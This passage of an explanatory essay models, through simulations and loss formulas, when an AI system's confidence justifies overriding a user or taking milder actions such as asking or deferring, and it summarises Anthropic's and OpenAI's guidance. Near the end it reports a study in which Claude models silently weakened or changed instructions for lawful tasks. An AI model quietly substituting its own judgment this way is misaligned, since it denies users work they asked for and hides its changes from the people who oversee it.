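If δ is 10% and the test approves half the time, at most 20% of its approvals are wrong. If it approves 10% of the time or less, the bound is 100% and guarantees nothing. Balaji gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data. 10% of the time it accepts every answer, and otherwise it accepts none. If the model's overall error rate is above the limit, every approval is wrong, but the procedure is still valid at δ = 10%.

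Real data can't show how often this happens, because the true error rates are unknown. Balaji therefore simulated scores with known error rates, drawing 20,000 sets of labelled cases for each setting. The table shows four of these settings for the standard test.

| Overall error rate | AUROC of the score | Labelled cases | Error limit | Draws in which the test fired | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
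| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

In the last row, the test approved a bad threshold in only about 0.25% of all draws, far below the permitted 10%. But it approved a good threshold even less often, so 69% of its approvals were wrong. A threshold passed only when its set of cases was unusually lucky. A company that acts only on approvals selects for that luck, just as an AI that acts only on high confidence selects for upward errors.

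The wrong approvals usually exceeded the error limit only slightly. In the 69% setting, the median wrong approval had an error rate of about 12.2%, compared with a limit of 11%. In every setting with enough failures to measure, the median excess was between 4% and 12% of the limit. In one other setting, the test gave approval only twice in 20,000 draws, and both times the error rate was more than one and a half times the limit.

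Balaji's own version of the test fixes the thresholds and their order beforehand, starting at one with comfortably more cases than the minimum and working downwards. On the real data, with the limit at three quarters of the overall error rate, this raised the share of draws in which the test fired from 10% to 28% and the share of answers accepted from 5% to 16%. A better score also helped. In simulations with an AUROC of 0.76, about 500 labelled problems were enough to accept half the answers, but with an AUROC of 0.66 even 3,000 were too few.

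The guarantee also no longer holds when the cases change, as when Balaji applied his thresholds to harder tasks or to the best of several answers. On the harder tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit by up to 28 percentage points. With best-of-N selection, it exceeded the limit in at most 5.6% of draws, but only because the system accepted nothing in most draws. Someone who checked only that the overall failure frequency stayed below 10% would have concluded that the test still worked.

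### Rare overrides with unknown outcomes

An override rule is hard to test because it is meant to apply rarely. In the earlier log-odds example, the corrected threshold let the AI override in one dispute in 3,000. The company would need about 87,000 disputes to collect 29 cases above the threshold, the minimum for testing a 10% limit on wrong overrides. The AI would be wrong in about 9% of those cases, which is within the limit. But to pass with only 29 cases, it would have to make no mistakes, which would happen only about 7% of the time, so the company would probably reject a good rule.

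Missing outcomes have the opposite effect and make bad rules look good. Suppose 10% of overrides fail but only half of the failures are discovered. The company sees a failure rate of 5%, and the chance that 29 overrides all appear successful rises from 5% to 23%. An override can itself hide the outcome. If the assistant enters its own markup formula and the shop owner doesn't notice, nobody will report that the accountant needed the old one.

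The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Fifty-nine disputes about the same definition of markup, all settled by the same textbook, are closer to one case than to 59. A company should count them as one case or sample disputes that have less in common.

### A second estimate from fresh evidence

A test on past cases gives an error rate for a group of disputes. To learn more about one dispute, the AI can make a second estimate after its confidence has passed the threshold. In the markup dispute, it might look at the owner's price lists from earlier years, which it had not used before, and use only those to estimate its chance of being right.

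Let x be the true log-odds that the AI is right. The original estimate is y₁ = x + e₁ and the new one is y₂ = x + e₂, with errors that average zero. The threshold t selects on y₁. If e₂ is independent of both x and e₁, knowing that y₁ passed reveals nothing about e₂, so

E[e₂ | y₁ > t] = E[e₂] = 0.

If the two errors are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, part of the selected error carries over:

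E[e₂ | y₁ > t] = ρ × E[e₁ | y₁ > t].

In the log-odds example, the estimates that passed a 90% threshold averaged 2.81, while the true values averaged 1.40, which is a probability of about 80%. The next table shows what a second estimate of the same disputes would average.

| Correlation between the errors | Average second estimate, in log-odds | The same as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 80% |
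| 0.5 | 2.11 | 89% |
| 0.75 | 2.46 | 92% |
| 1 | 2.81 | 94% |

When the assistant asks the same model again, the errors in the two estimates may be highly correlated. If the model was wrong about what the column was for, it will probably be wrong again in a new conversation, and hiding its earlier answer removes only the bias towards that answer. With a correlation of 0.75, the second estimate would average above the threshold and seem to confirm the override. A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones. Other kinds of evidence are more likely to have independent errors, so the assistant could run the disputed code, find the original document, or ask the spreadsheet's owner who reads it.

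Even an independent second estimate is subject to the satisficer's curse if it has to pass a threshold of its own. If the AI in the example may override only when two independent estimates both exceed 90%, it overrides in 1.6% of disputes instead of 6%. Its error rate falls from 22% to 14%, which is still above the 10% that the threshold implies. The AI does better if it combines the estimates and shrinks the result. If the original estimate is 95% and the independent one is 70%, the AI's real chance of being right is about 77%, so it should defer.

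This adds only modest work, because the AI has to look for new evidence only in the few disputes that pass the first threshold. But it has to count all the evidence it finds, because if it keeps searching until something supports its view, it is selecting on luck again.

### Comparing milder actions

Instead of overriding the user, an AI that is fairly sure of its answer can state its disagreement and then comply, ask for the reason behind the request, pause until the user confirms, or refer the question to someone else. The loss formula for overrides extends to these actions.

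Let a be the probability that an action leads to the AI's answer being used when that answer is right, and b the same probability when it is wrong. Let k be the cost of the action itself, such as the user's time. As before, W is the cost of wrongly using the AI's answer, M is the cost of wrongly following the user, and p is the AI's real chance of being right. The expected cost of the action is

k + p(1 − a)M + (1 − p)bW.

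Complying silently costs pM, so the action is better than silence when

p > (k + bW) / (aM + bW).

An override has a = b = 1 and k = 0, so its threshold is the original W/(W + M). The next table uses W = 9 and M = 1, with invented but plausible values for the rest. Its last two columns give the expected loss in the cases the AI overrode in the log-odds example, where it averaged about 94% confidence but was right only 78% of the time.

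| Action | a | b | k | Better than silence if p exceeds | Cost if the AI is right 94% of the time | Cost if it is right 78% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| State the disagreement, then comply | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 29% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ask for the user's reason | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Pause until the user confirms | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 38% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
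| Refer to a third person | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 44% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Override | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.54 | 1.98 |

Inflated confidence hardly matters for the milder actions. If the AI believes it is right 94% of the time but is actually right 78% of the time, the expected harm from an override is almost four times what the AI estimates. The expected harm from asking for a reason changes very little, because the user still decides and usually keeps the right answer when the AI is wrong. An AI with unreliable confidence can therefore safely use a milder action in many disputes where it couldn't safely override.

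Having milder actions available also raises the threshold for overriding. A 90% threshold is based on the assumption that the only alternative is to comply silently. If the AI can also refer the question to a third person, with the losses given in the table, overriding has the lowest expected loss only when p exceeds about 95.5%.

These results depend on the user listening and on there being time to ask. If a user almost never changes their mind, *a* is close to zero, and the AI's only useful options are to comply or override. Pausing is dangerous if a car is about to hit something, and a third person can't help if nobody can reach them before a payment goes out. Frequent interruptions also increase *k* and may reduce *a*, because people stop reading objections that appear in every conversation.

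### The cost of justified overrides forgone

A company that forbids overrides prevents the right ones along with the wrong ones. Of 1,000 disputes in the log-odds example, about 60 pass the 90% threshold, and the AI is right in 47 of those. If it overrides the user in all 60, its mistakes cause a loss of about 120 in the units above. If it complies silently, it gives up 47 right answers, for a loss of 47. If it asks for the user's reason each time, the loss is about 23.

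Suppose instead that the AI's confidence is accurate and it is right in 94% of the 60 disputes. The expected loss is then about 32 if it overrides and about 56 if it complies silently, so banning overrides would do real harm if silence were the only alternative. If the AI can ask instead, the expected loss is about 26, so the ban no longer does harm.

The loss from a ban also depends on how often the AI is right in disputes. In this example it is right only half the time, and even an AI that knew its exact chance of being right would override in just 14 disputes per 1,000. Replacing those overrides with silence would lose about 3.4. Too much deference loses far more when the AI is usually right, as in the earlier case where shrinking towards the wrong average lost about 70 per 1,000. A company that tests its threshold and gets no approval should still estimate what its assistant loses by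 deferring.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both direct their models towards the milder actions in ordinary disputes. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic writes that Claude may voice concern when someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, but must accept that the choice is theirs. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested than for those a user requested. Overriding the owner by entering a different formula would fall under the higher standard, because the owner didn't ask for that formula.

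Two other parts of the constitution correspond to W and M. Anthropic tells Claude to consider how severe and how reversible a harm would be, which affects how bad a wrong override would be. It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice", because such responses have downsides too. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. If Claude's confidence is 95% and well calibrated, a policy of overriding would wrongly overrule about 50 of them.

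In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own aim but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. OpenAI argues that if models chose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

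In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases people did not foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives where needed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI's idea of honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty.

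Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to these rules for serious harm, but neither ties the rules to a confidence figure. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others, and OpenAI sets safety boundaries that users can't remove. These exceptions depend mainly on what could go wrong, so even a very confident model doesn't get general permission to overrule users about their own affairs.

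Models don't always behave this way. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instructions without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted about three quarters of the time that it had substituted its own judgment.

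AlShikh counted departures from the instructions, so his figures don't measure how often the models' versions were worse or how confident the models were. But a silent change is an override that gives the user no chance to object, so it never becomes a recorded dispute, and a company that tests its threshold only on recorded disputes will miss it.
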